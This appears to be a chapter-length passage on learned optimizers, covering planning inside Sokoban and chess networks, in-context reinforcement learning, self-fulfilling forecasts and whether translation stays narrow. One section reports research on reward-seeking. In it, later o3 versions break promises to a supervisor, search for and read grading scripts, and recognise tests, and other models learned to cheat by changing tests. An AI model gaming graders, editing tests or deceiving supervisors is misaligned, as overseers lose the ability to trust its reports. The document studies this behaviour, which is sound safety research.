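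If the network works out its route step by step, extra time should help. The researchers made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and the networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the improvement must come from further calculation. A recurrent network without the grid of numbers didn't improve. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grows for hard levels and shrinks for medium ones, presumably because the network needs less time for medium levels as it trains.

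Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so they left open what the network was calculating.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but predicted far better than probes that received the board itself.

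When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the player had made the moves. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the predictions became more accurate with each pass.

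To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The network normally chose the short one. The researchers then changed its stored numbers so that, according to the probes, it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. They counted the change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

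| What the researchers redirected | Success, by layer | Success with random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

After such a change, the rest of the decoded plan shifted to the long route. The stored directions therefore affect what the network does many moves later. The plans became readable at about the point in training when extra time began to help.

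### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 *channels* across its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square. In one channel, for example, the number is high wherever a box will later move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that carry parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37. Editing the channels for box movements changed the next move as intended in 86% of cases.

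They could then trace in the weights how the network builds a route. Suppose a box has to move several squares to the right to reach a target. The channel for "right" first becomes active next to the box and next to the target. A small set of weights, the same for every square, extends this activity one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two pieces meet. Other, weaker weights let a route turn, so routes tend to go straight until blocked.

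Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route form. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

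The extension weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a model of the game. They also work far beyond the training levels. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40-by-40-square level by making these weights 1.4 times as strong.

They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer that acts toward a goal, unlike the transformers that fit regression problems. There is a good case that it meets the definition Hubinger and colleagues use, because it produces candidate routes, drops the blocked ones and selects among the rest. Its objective is harder to find, because no single part of the network scores whole plans. The closest thing to a score is the strength of activity along a route, which targets increase and obstacles reduce.

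That score differs from the training objective. Training subtracts a little reward for every step, but the activity along a route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference does little harm in Sokoban, but it's a real example of a network whose learned objective approximates the one its programmers specified.

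The account is incomplete because 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. The network's design, with its grid of numbers and repeated passes, suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a conventional network without repeated passes, but it's unclear how far this extends to other designs and environments.

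### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a transformer with a hand-written search. They removed the search and examined the transformer alone, which picks a move in a single pass and still plays strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Unlike the Sokoban network, it learned from the results of an explicit search, so training rewarded it for reaching in one pass the conclusions a search program reaches by trying out moves.

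In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the chess network Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. They tested for this kind of dependence on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They replaced Leela's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered board, and measured how much less it then favoured the right move.

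Replacing the activity at the square of the player's *second* move, h4 in the example, reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower it to 37%. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

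The researchers also found a part of the network that carries this information back to where the first move is decided. It is one of the 24 attention operations in its layer, and it often links the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting that link to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 links in the same operation.

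Later work confirms that the network uses information about future moves, but the mechanism depends heavily on the position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was faint. The link that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the example. Their selection of puzzles had raised the share of such captures from 47% to 83%. In some other types of puzzle, no single attention operation had much effect.

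Cruz tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't done, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line, as expected if the two lines compete. But Cruz concedes that the results can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A memorized pattern such as "sacrifice the knight here, then give mate with the rook there" would also involve the later square.

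### Looking ahead and choosing another move

A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice at a middle layer but not at the final one, and the network sometimes missed a checkmate as a result. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices and attacks.

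The researchers weakened this preference by shifting the network's activity in one late layer. The network then solved 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles that it had previously solved only in its middle layers. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It gained 519 solutions and lost 129 that it had previously found.

Training didn't favor caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran on them the search that produces Leela's training data, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. Safe play is probably a good habit in ordinary games, but the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong. So a network can both search and rely on habits, and finding a search inside it isn't enough to predict what it will do.

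### How far stored evaluation can go

Strong chess doesn't by itself show that a network looks ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. It learned from 15.3 billion estimates made by Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. To play, the transformer rated every legal move and played the one it rated highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles.

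Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the network's training data, so Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization. They suggest that the network learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But it could also have learned very many patterns that apply to new positions, much as the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied do arithmetic by combining partial rules. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the network plays and didn't examine how it arrives at its ratings.

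Their tests of different depths are also inconclusive. They trained smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Networks with eight layers solved 80% of a set of puzzles and those with two layers solved 55%, which fits a calculation that proceeds in steps. But 16 layers raised the score only to 81%, and with 32 layers it was 80%, so room for a longer search didn't improve the results.

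The network also had a weakness that a planner would be less likely to have. In some easily won positions, it rated several moves almost equally and switched between ways of winning without completing any of them. It kept no memory from one move to the next, whereas the Sokoban network keeps its plan.

Explicit search still adds a lot of playing strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations. With a gap that size, the stronger player should win about 96% of the points. Any look-ahead inside the network is therefore a poor substitute for explicit search. The commenter who expected in 2019 that heuristics could play chess well was largely right about the level of play, although at least one strong network also uses some look-ahead.

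### Many positions or many goals

A network can face enormously varied positions while its goal stays the same. In Sokoban the boxes always have to reach the targets, and in chess the aim is always to win. Conversely, an agent may have to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it does well enough.

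Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent observes the full state, and every state can eventually lead to every other. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. A *world model* is an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every such probability.

A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate with an error of at most

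$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent does at least 90% as well as the best one on goals with up to 11 sub-goals, it must encode the probability of a 50% outcome to within 24 percentage points. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 7.5 points. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must encode the probability to within about 7 points if it can match that rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals.

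The proof recovers the probabilities by making the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent chooses whether success means the door opening on more than $k$ of the next 100 presses, or on $k$ or fewer. A competent agent picks the first option when $k$ is 40 and the second when $k$ is 90. Its choice changes at a value of $k$ close to 70, which reveals the probability.

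The result is different for an agent with only immediate goals, which it has to achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent performs perfectly on all these goals, we can't infer anything useful about the size of the probabilities from its performance, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

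The theorem is about the information in an agent's choices and doesn't show that the agent plans with a world model. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would contain the same information. But for long goals the table would be impossibly large, so a network would have the same reason to compute its actions, rather than look them up, as it has to compute regression weights. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

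Neither Sokoban nor chess meets the theorem's conditions. Many states can't lead back to earlier ones, since a Sokoban box pushed into a corner can't be moved out and captured chess pieces don't return. The networks also have only one goal. The partial model of pushes in the Sokoban network therefore needs a different explanation. The variety of levels is a plausible one, because a list of moves would have been enough for a single fixed level.

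Limiting an AI service to one task may leave both kinds of variation in place. A warehouse robot that only fetches things could still receive thousands of different sequences of instructions in a building whose layout keeps changing. Sokoban shows that training on one task can be enough for a network to learn to plan. The network's plans select actions for their effects, which fitting a line doesn't require. But the plans researchers have found in these networks consist of steps and pushes on a small grid, or of moves on 64 squares. None of them refer to the computer that runs the game or the people who trained the network.

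## Fitting data versus steering the world

Four components of a learned optimizer help explain how fitting a line differs from planning pushes in Sokoban: what the optimizer searches over, the objective it uses to score options, where it gets its information, and what its output affects. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues wanted researchers to find ways to detect much the same things inside a network, namely whether it optimizes, what it optimizes for, and what information it uses.

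The table adds a third system, a language model that acts through software tools by running commands, editing files and sending messages.

| Component | Regression transformer | Sokoban network | Agent with software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches over | Weights that might fit the examples | Routes for the boxes and the player | Possible commands, edits and messages, if it searches at all |
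| Objective | Squared error on the examples | Strength of activity along a route, a rough stand-in for solving the level | Uncertain: the user's request, passing a test, a grader's approval |
| Information | The examples in its input | The board, its stored plan, and what its weights encode about pushes | Instructions, files, results of earlier actions, and everything it learned in training |
| What its output affects | Nothing that it later receives | The board, and so its next input | Files, accounts and people, and so its next input |

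If the regression transformer is an optimizer, it is a *data-fitting optimizer*, which searches for a model or parameter that fits the data in its input. A *world-directed optimizer* chooses actions by their predicted effects on an environment. The Sokoban network matches this description, although its environment is a small grid.

### Why the regression optimizer seems harmless

The two kinds of optimizer solve different mathematical problems:

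$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w L(w; D) \qquad\qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

On the left, $D$ is the set of examples and $L$ is the error. The examples are already in the input when the search begins, and no choice of $w$ can change them. On the right, $s$ is the present state of the world, $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $U$ measures how good that state is. Stating this problem requires a prediction of what the action will do, and the regression problem has no term for such a prediction.

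Training also gives the regression transformer no reason to influence anything. The researchers draw each problem at random, regardless of the network's earlier answers, so no answer can make later problems easier. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the fitted model as stored in the transformer's short-term memory rather than in its learned weights, so it disappears with the sequence that produced it.

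More computing power wouldn't change this. A larger network could get closer to the least-squares answer, but once it has that answer, no extra resources or influence could further reduce the error on the examples. The predictions could still do a lot of harm, for example if a bank used them to refuse people loans, but that effect wouldn't be why the network produced them. This resembles Drexler's picture of an episodic service.

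### Why it might still matter

In von Oswald and colleagues' sequence experiments, the network developed an optimizer as a by-product of training to predict the next item. Developers who train a network to predict something therefore can't assume it contains no optimizer just because they never specified one.

The machinery could also serve another objective with very little change. Suppose each example describes an action $x_i$ and the reward $r_i$ that followed. Fitting weights to these pairs gives an estimate of the reward for any action, and a system can then choose

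$$a = \arg\max_a \; \hat{w} \cdot x_a$$

If there are two buttons and each has its own weight, least squares sets each weight to that button's average reward. A button that paid out on two of three presses gets 0.67, and one that paid out on one of four gets 0.25. This is ordinary regression, but adding a comparison of the two estimates turns it into a way of choosing actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the theoretical work on transformers from fitting examples to improving behaviour.

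The argument for harmlessness is convincing for the regression transformers, since their training never rewards that final comparison. But the argument depends on their objective, their information and the effects of their output, not on how they search. It therefore doesn't show that a network would be harmless if it ran the same kind of search but differed in those three respects.

### Does an optimizer have to search?

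The strict definition, from Hubinger and colleagues, requires an internal search and an explicit objective. They distinguish a network's learned objective from its *behavioral objective*, the one an observer would infer from what the network does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but it isn't useful to know this.

They focus on search because they expect it to produce coherent attempts to move the world in some direction, and they worry most about objectives that extend to the real world. In a footnote, however, they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives.

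Abram Demski responded in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output the best. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and every turn affects which turns are still possible. Demski thinks a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but steer by formula, without search. It would then fall outside the definition, even though it pursues its target very effectively.

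Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has to make good moves in a real game, which is a control problem, and it chooses them by searching through imagined games, which is selection. The search is only as good as the program's model of the game. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory, because selection happens on the map while the success of control depends on the territory.

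In these terms, the regression transformer does something like selection without control, a thermostat does control without selection, and the Sokoban network does both.

In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that a learned optimizer needn't search. He distinguished *mesa-search*, an internal optimization algorithm such as planning, from *mesa-control*, which is any strategy, even a memorized one, that effectively steers toward an objective. Demski considers a searching system and a non-searching one equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

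Demski also doubts that anyone can say where search ends. Methods range gradually from brute-force search to search guided by rules of thumb, then to methods like Newton's that exploit a problem's structure, then to calculus, which finds the answer directly, and finally to decision trees and lookup tables. The methods that might explain in-context regression fall in the middle of this range, and none of them would make a transformer steer anything.

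Richard Ngo pointed out that the wider definition includes any highly competent policy. To narrow it, Demski proposed excluding "totally myopic" systems, such as a question-answering system that gives each answer without regard to anything later, but couldn't say exactly what "totally myopic" should mean.

Humans are a difficult case for the strict definition. Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of learned optimizers and refer to an objective function stored in the human brain, but critics doubt that any part of the brain encodes one. A network can also pursue the wrong goal without obviously searching for anything. In one experiment, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

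The best argument for keeping part of the strict definition concerns the objective rather than the search. Demski observes that there is little reason for a system that has learned one bad habit to develop others that serve the same end, unless it represents a goal separately and derives its behaviour from that goal. A system with such a goal could pursue the same wrong outcome in many unfamiliar situations. Whether a system has a separate goal therefore seems a better guide to danger than whether it compares candidates one by one.

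### Learning from reward in the input

Some networks learn during use in a way that resembles regression, but their outputs determine what data they receive next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to play *bandit* games, named after slot machines. Each game has several arms, and each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. The network received its past actions and rewards as input, and kept its memory within each game but not between games. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward per game. The payout probabilities differed in every game, so the network had to find the best arm each time.

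The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 games. The epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The Gittins index is based on the best possible strategy for a closely related problem.

| Game | Random | Epsilon-greedy | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
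| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 413.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the larger game, the weakness was in the training. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it performed as well as that method.

UCB1 gives each arm a score that combines its average reward $\hat{\mu}_i$ with a bonus for being little tried:

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_i}}$$

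Here $t$ is the number of pulls so far, $T_i$ is how many of them were on arm $i$, and $c$ is an adjustable constant. After 100 pulls, with $c = 1$, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 50 pulls scores about 1.03. An arm that has averaged 0.5 over five pulls scores about 1.86, so UCB1 tries it again. A network that learned this rule would arguably meet the strict definition, since it would compare every arm on an explicit score. But Duan and colleagues measured rewards, not the network's internal workings, and several simple rules earn nearly as much reward.

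The regression experiments and the bandit game differ more clearly in what the output affects than in the search. Researchers choose the example points in the regression experiments, whereas a bandit player learns about an arm only by pulling it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximizing reward over several rounds implicitly requires the network to explore as fast as possible, since early discoveries increase later rewards. Demski counts the bandit game as a control problem for the related reason that the player actually receives the outcome of every pull, including the experimental ones.

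Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that this line of research came closest to producing learned optimizers. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* agreed that training may find something that itself searches, but thought a system that plays bandit problems by updating its estimates was probably benign. The commenter worried more that restrictions on the training process might not apply to the process it produces.

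In Duan and colleagues' experiment, training explicitly rewarded success. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got similar behaviour from a transformer trained only to predict. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many instances of a job and recorded everything each program did as it improved. Then they trained the transformer to predict the next action in these records:

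$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards in record $n$, $o$ is the current observation, and $a$ is the action the program took. The programs got better over time, so predicting them accurately required the transformer to predict improvement. In one job, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 room, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations. With its weights fixed, the transformer improved by trial and error with less experience than the programs it had imitated needed.

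Their bandit test suggests that the transformer was responding to the rewards themselves. During training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time. The test reversed this, and the transformer did better than a network trained by Duan and colleagues' method. A transformer trained only on records of expert play did poorly on both kinds of game. However, the transformer trained on records of improving play may have been continuing a familiar pattern, in which players repeat rewarded actions, without having reward as a goal.

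A network trained to fit data can even be used as an agent. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies transformers trained on records of pulls and rewards from bandit games, each labelled with the best arm. A transformer minimizes its prediction error by giving each arm the probability that it is the best one, given the record. If that probability is 70% for one arm and 30% for another, a program that picks arms at random with these probabilities will mostly use the better-looking arm but keep testing the other. This established strategy is called *posterior sampling*. The paper investigates whether transformers behave this way. If one does, the exploration comes from using its predictions to choose arms, and the network itself needn't have any objective beyond accurate prediction.

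*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) also extends how long such learning can last, by compressing a long history into a memory of fixed size. The system matched the original method's final performance with a much shorter input. A longer memory gives a network more time to learn from the consequences of its actions, which makes it less safe to assume that each episode starts afresh.

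### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor whose answers stay private controls nothing, but published predictions can affect the outcomes they predict. Demski mentions objectives that depend on the search's own choices but sets them aside as a curiosity. They are quite realistic for predictors that many people rely on.

Suppose a system publishes an estimate $p$ of the probability that a bank will fail, and customers withdraw their money when $p$ is high. Let the actual probability of failure be $0.1 + 0.8p$. The system's score is the squared difference between $p$ and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

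| Published probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 50% is the only accurate one, but it has the highest expected error because the outcome is then hardest to predict. The system gets a lower expected error by announcing that failure is certain, which helps cause the failure.

The training method determines which answer the system learns. Supervised training treats each recorded result as given and moves the prediction toward it. When the system predicts a 60% chance of failure, the bank fails 58% of the time, so training lowers the prediction until it settles at 50%. Reinforcement learning favours predictions that lead to lower error, including through their effect on customers. Raising the prediction from 60% to 70% reduces the expected error from 0.244 to 0.226, so reinforcement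 learning pushes it toward 100%. If the prediction starts below 50%, reinforcement learning pushes it toward zero. A company that published several versions of the system and kept the best-scoring one would create the same pressure without reinforcement learning.

This predictor may not plan or give any weight to later predictions. It could have just learned that extreme numbers score well. But it would still steer, so a useful definition of "totally myopic" must rule out both concern for the future and choosing an answer for its effect on the event it describes. Training on a fixed collection of text meets this second condition because predictions can't change text that is already written, but training on how people respond to a system's answers may not meet it.

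### Teaching a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to target the process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A habit that happens to earn reward doesn't count. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

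To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is probably reward-seeking.

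Højmark and colleagues needed the contrast because an earlier version of the test had failed. In that version, they described only one authority's preference at a time to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. The models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, apparently because they treated the described preference as one their favoured authority would share.

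Using this method, researchers found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 were more likely to do what the grader wanted. They tested four versions from a run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the trend held whether the grader's preference conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, or European law. Behavior changed much less across versions when the conflict was between authorities and didn't involve the grader.

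They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It then turned out to need the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore honest mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

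The method also distinguished the original models from versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

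All the evidence about how o3 changed during reinforcement learning comes from one run, mostly on short programming problems, and the increase was weaker in two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the researchers checked several other explanations, including that later versions absorb documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

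These experiments show that o3's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but not that it searches through possible actions, so they fit mesa-control better than the strict definition of an optimizer. They also suggest a limit to what varied training can achieve. In the maze example with red doors, adding doors of other colours would separate the intended goal from the wrong one. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding variety may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well in every new environment too.

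### How a change would show

Similar tests could show whether a data-fitting optimizer had become world-directed. The most direct one would keep the data the same and change only the consequences of the answer. For example, a predictor might receive the same figures about a bank twice, and be told once that nobody will see its forecast and once that customers will. Different forecasts wouldn't be enough to show steering, since publication can change the true probability. But if the system forecast 100% when it could have given an accurate 50%, and did so only when the forecast was public, that would be strong evidence of steering.

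Another sign that a network is steering the world would be that it makes larger errors now to reduce its errors later. A regression experiment could be modified so that each prediction can influence which example point comes next. A network that only fits data would still give its best estimate every time, while one that steers the world might give a worse estimate if that led to easier points. Researchers could train one group of networks on fixed sequences and another with reinforcement learning over the whole sequence, to test whether this behavior depends on the training method.

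Evidence from inside the network would be stronger. Researchers found information about future moves stored in a network that plays Sokoban, and editing it changed what the network did. For a predictor, the equivalent would be finding a representation of what happens after it answers, such as readers' reactions, and showing that editing this representation changes the answer while the representation of the data stays the same. Finding information about readers' behavior wouldn't be enough, because a predictor may need that information to forecast accurately.

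A system might also start looking for information that matters only for its score. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 from the training run searched for grading scripts and read them in up to a third of samples. The regression transformer can't do this because it has no way to request information.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their method many times before it worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, the method might have failed. Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

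## Machine translation as a test of what counts as narrow

Most people would call a translation system narrow, because it only turns a text in one language into the same text in another. But a text can be about anything, so a good translator may need to know about almost any subject. Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe AI service, and developers now often use general language models for it that can do far more than translate.

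### What a translator has to know

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, came to think that computers would not match good human translators in the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued this with a short story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story ends with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and French has a different word for each, *stylo* and *parc*. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen.

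Warren Weaver, another pioneer, had suggested in 1949 that a reader can work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. A program that only checks which words occur together can't distinguish "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, but "pen" means something different in each.

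Colleagues proposed giving the computer the facts it lacked. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know far more facts than they could store. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven, and works these facts out when they matter. Similarly, a list of the bigger object in every pair drawn from 10,000 kinds would have about 50 million entries, but a system that stored 10,000 typical sizes could compare any two. So a translator needs procedures as well as stored facts, though comparing two sizes is much simpler than running a search.

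Translating a pronoun can require the same knowledge. Take the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." "It" refers to the trophy, so in French it becomes *il*, because the word for trophy is masculine. If we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase and becomes *elle*, because the word for suitcase is feminine. A translator into German can ignore the problem, because *Pokal* and *Koffer* are both masculine and "it" becomes *er* in both cases. How much a translator has to know depends on the pair of languages as well as on the text.

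*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested translation systems on 1,200 ambiguous Chinese sentences, arranged in pairs. In one pair, the phrases differ only in their last word, but one means "Repair the legs of the table" and the other means "The hammer that repairs the table". Readers can tell which structure is meant because tables have legs but not hammers. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether a system gave the correct translation a higher probability than one based on the wrong reading.

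The better system, a transformer trained on nine million sentence pairs, was right 60.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In 69% of the test pairs it got exactly one sentence right, meaning it applied the same reading to both. Together, these figures imply that it got both right in only about a quarter of the pairs. It seems to have learned a usual reading for each ambiguous phrase, with little ability to change it when the facts required.

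BERT, a language model trained on general English text, did better without seeing the Chinese. On the 1,124 cases in which the English alone reveals the answer, its larger version preferred the sensible translation 71% of the time. He et al. warn against comparing this directly with the translation systems' scores, but the result suggests that models learn things from general text that they don't learn from nine million translated sentences. Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (2023) that pretrained knowledge helps. For example, one Chinese verb can mean either "carry on the back" or "recite". An ordinary system wrote that schools require students to recite their school bags, while a system built on a pretrained model correctly chose "carry".

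Training on translations alone might teach this knowledge badly because few sentences depend on it. Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might not occur once in a whole article. If one sentence in 200 depends on such knowledge, a system that fails only on those still gets 99.5% right, which leaves little error for training to correct.

All these systems were tiny by today's standards, and current language models resolve Bar-Hillel's sentence easily. Something close to the universal encyclopedia turned out to be possible. Developers got it by training networks to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it unrelated to translation, rather than by writing it themselves.

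### Why Drexler expected a safe translator

Drexler agreed that translation needs knowledge without any clear limit, and expected knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering to improve it. He used translation to argue that developers can constrain an AI system by restricting what they train it to do instead of restricting its knowledge.

Drexler's argument begins with the form of the job, which ends once the system has taken in one text and returned another. Developers train the system for quality and efficiency. Any computation that doesn't improve the current translation wastes resources, so thorough optimization should remove it. The system might know a lot about military strategy, but would use it only to find the right word for a manoeuvre. Drexler saw little point in describing such a system as an agent with preferences about the future. He said the same of the process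 that develops translators, which is also a bounded task.

He concluded only that even superhuman knowledge of the world "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior". He left open how many other tasks are like translation in this respect, and he warned that similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximized profit without constraints.

The part about efficiency carries most of the weight, and a formula makes it easier to check. Suppose training maximizes

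$$Q - \lambda C$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the current translation, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $\lambda$ is how much the developers care about cost. An extra computation is worth keeping only if it raises $Q$ by more than $\lambda$ times what it costs. Planning for next week doesn't raise $Q$ at all, so a perfect optimizer would remove it however small $\lambda$ is.

Gradient descent is not a perfect optimizer, and it adjusts a network whose size the developers have already chosen. An ordinary transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever its weights are. For a translation of a given length, $C$ is therefore a constant:

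$$\nabla_\theta C = 0$$

The cost term then has no effect on the weights, and nothing in training favors removing machinery that doesn't harm the translations. The pressure Drexler described has to come from elsewhere. Developers can choose a smaller network, which leaves less room for anything unnecessary, or penalize length in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They have commercial reasons to do both, so his premise is plausible, but it describes what developers do more than what training does by itself.

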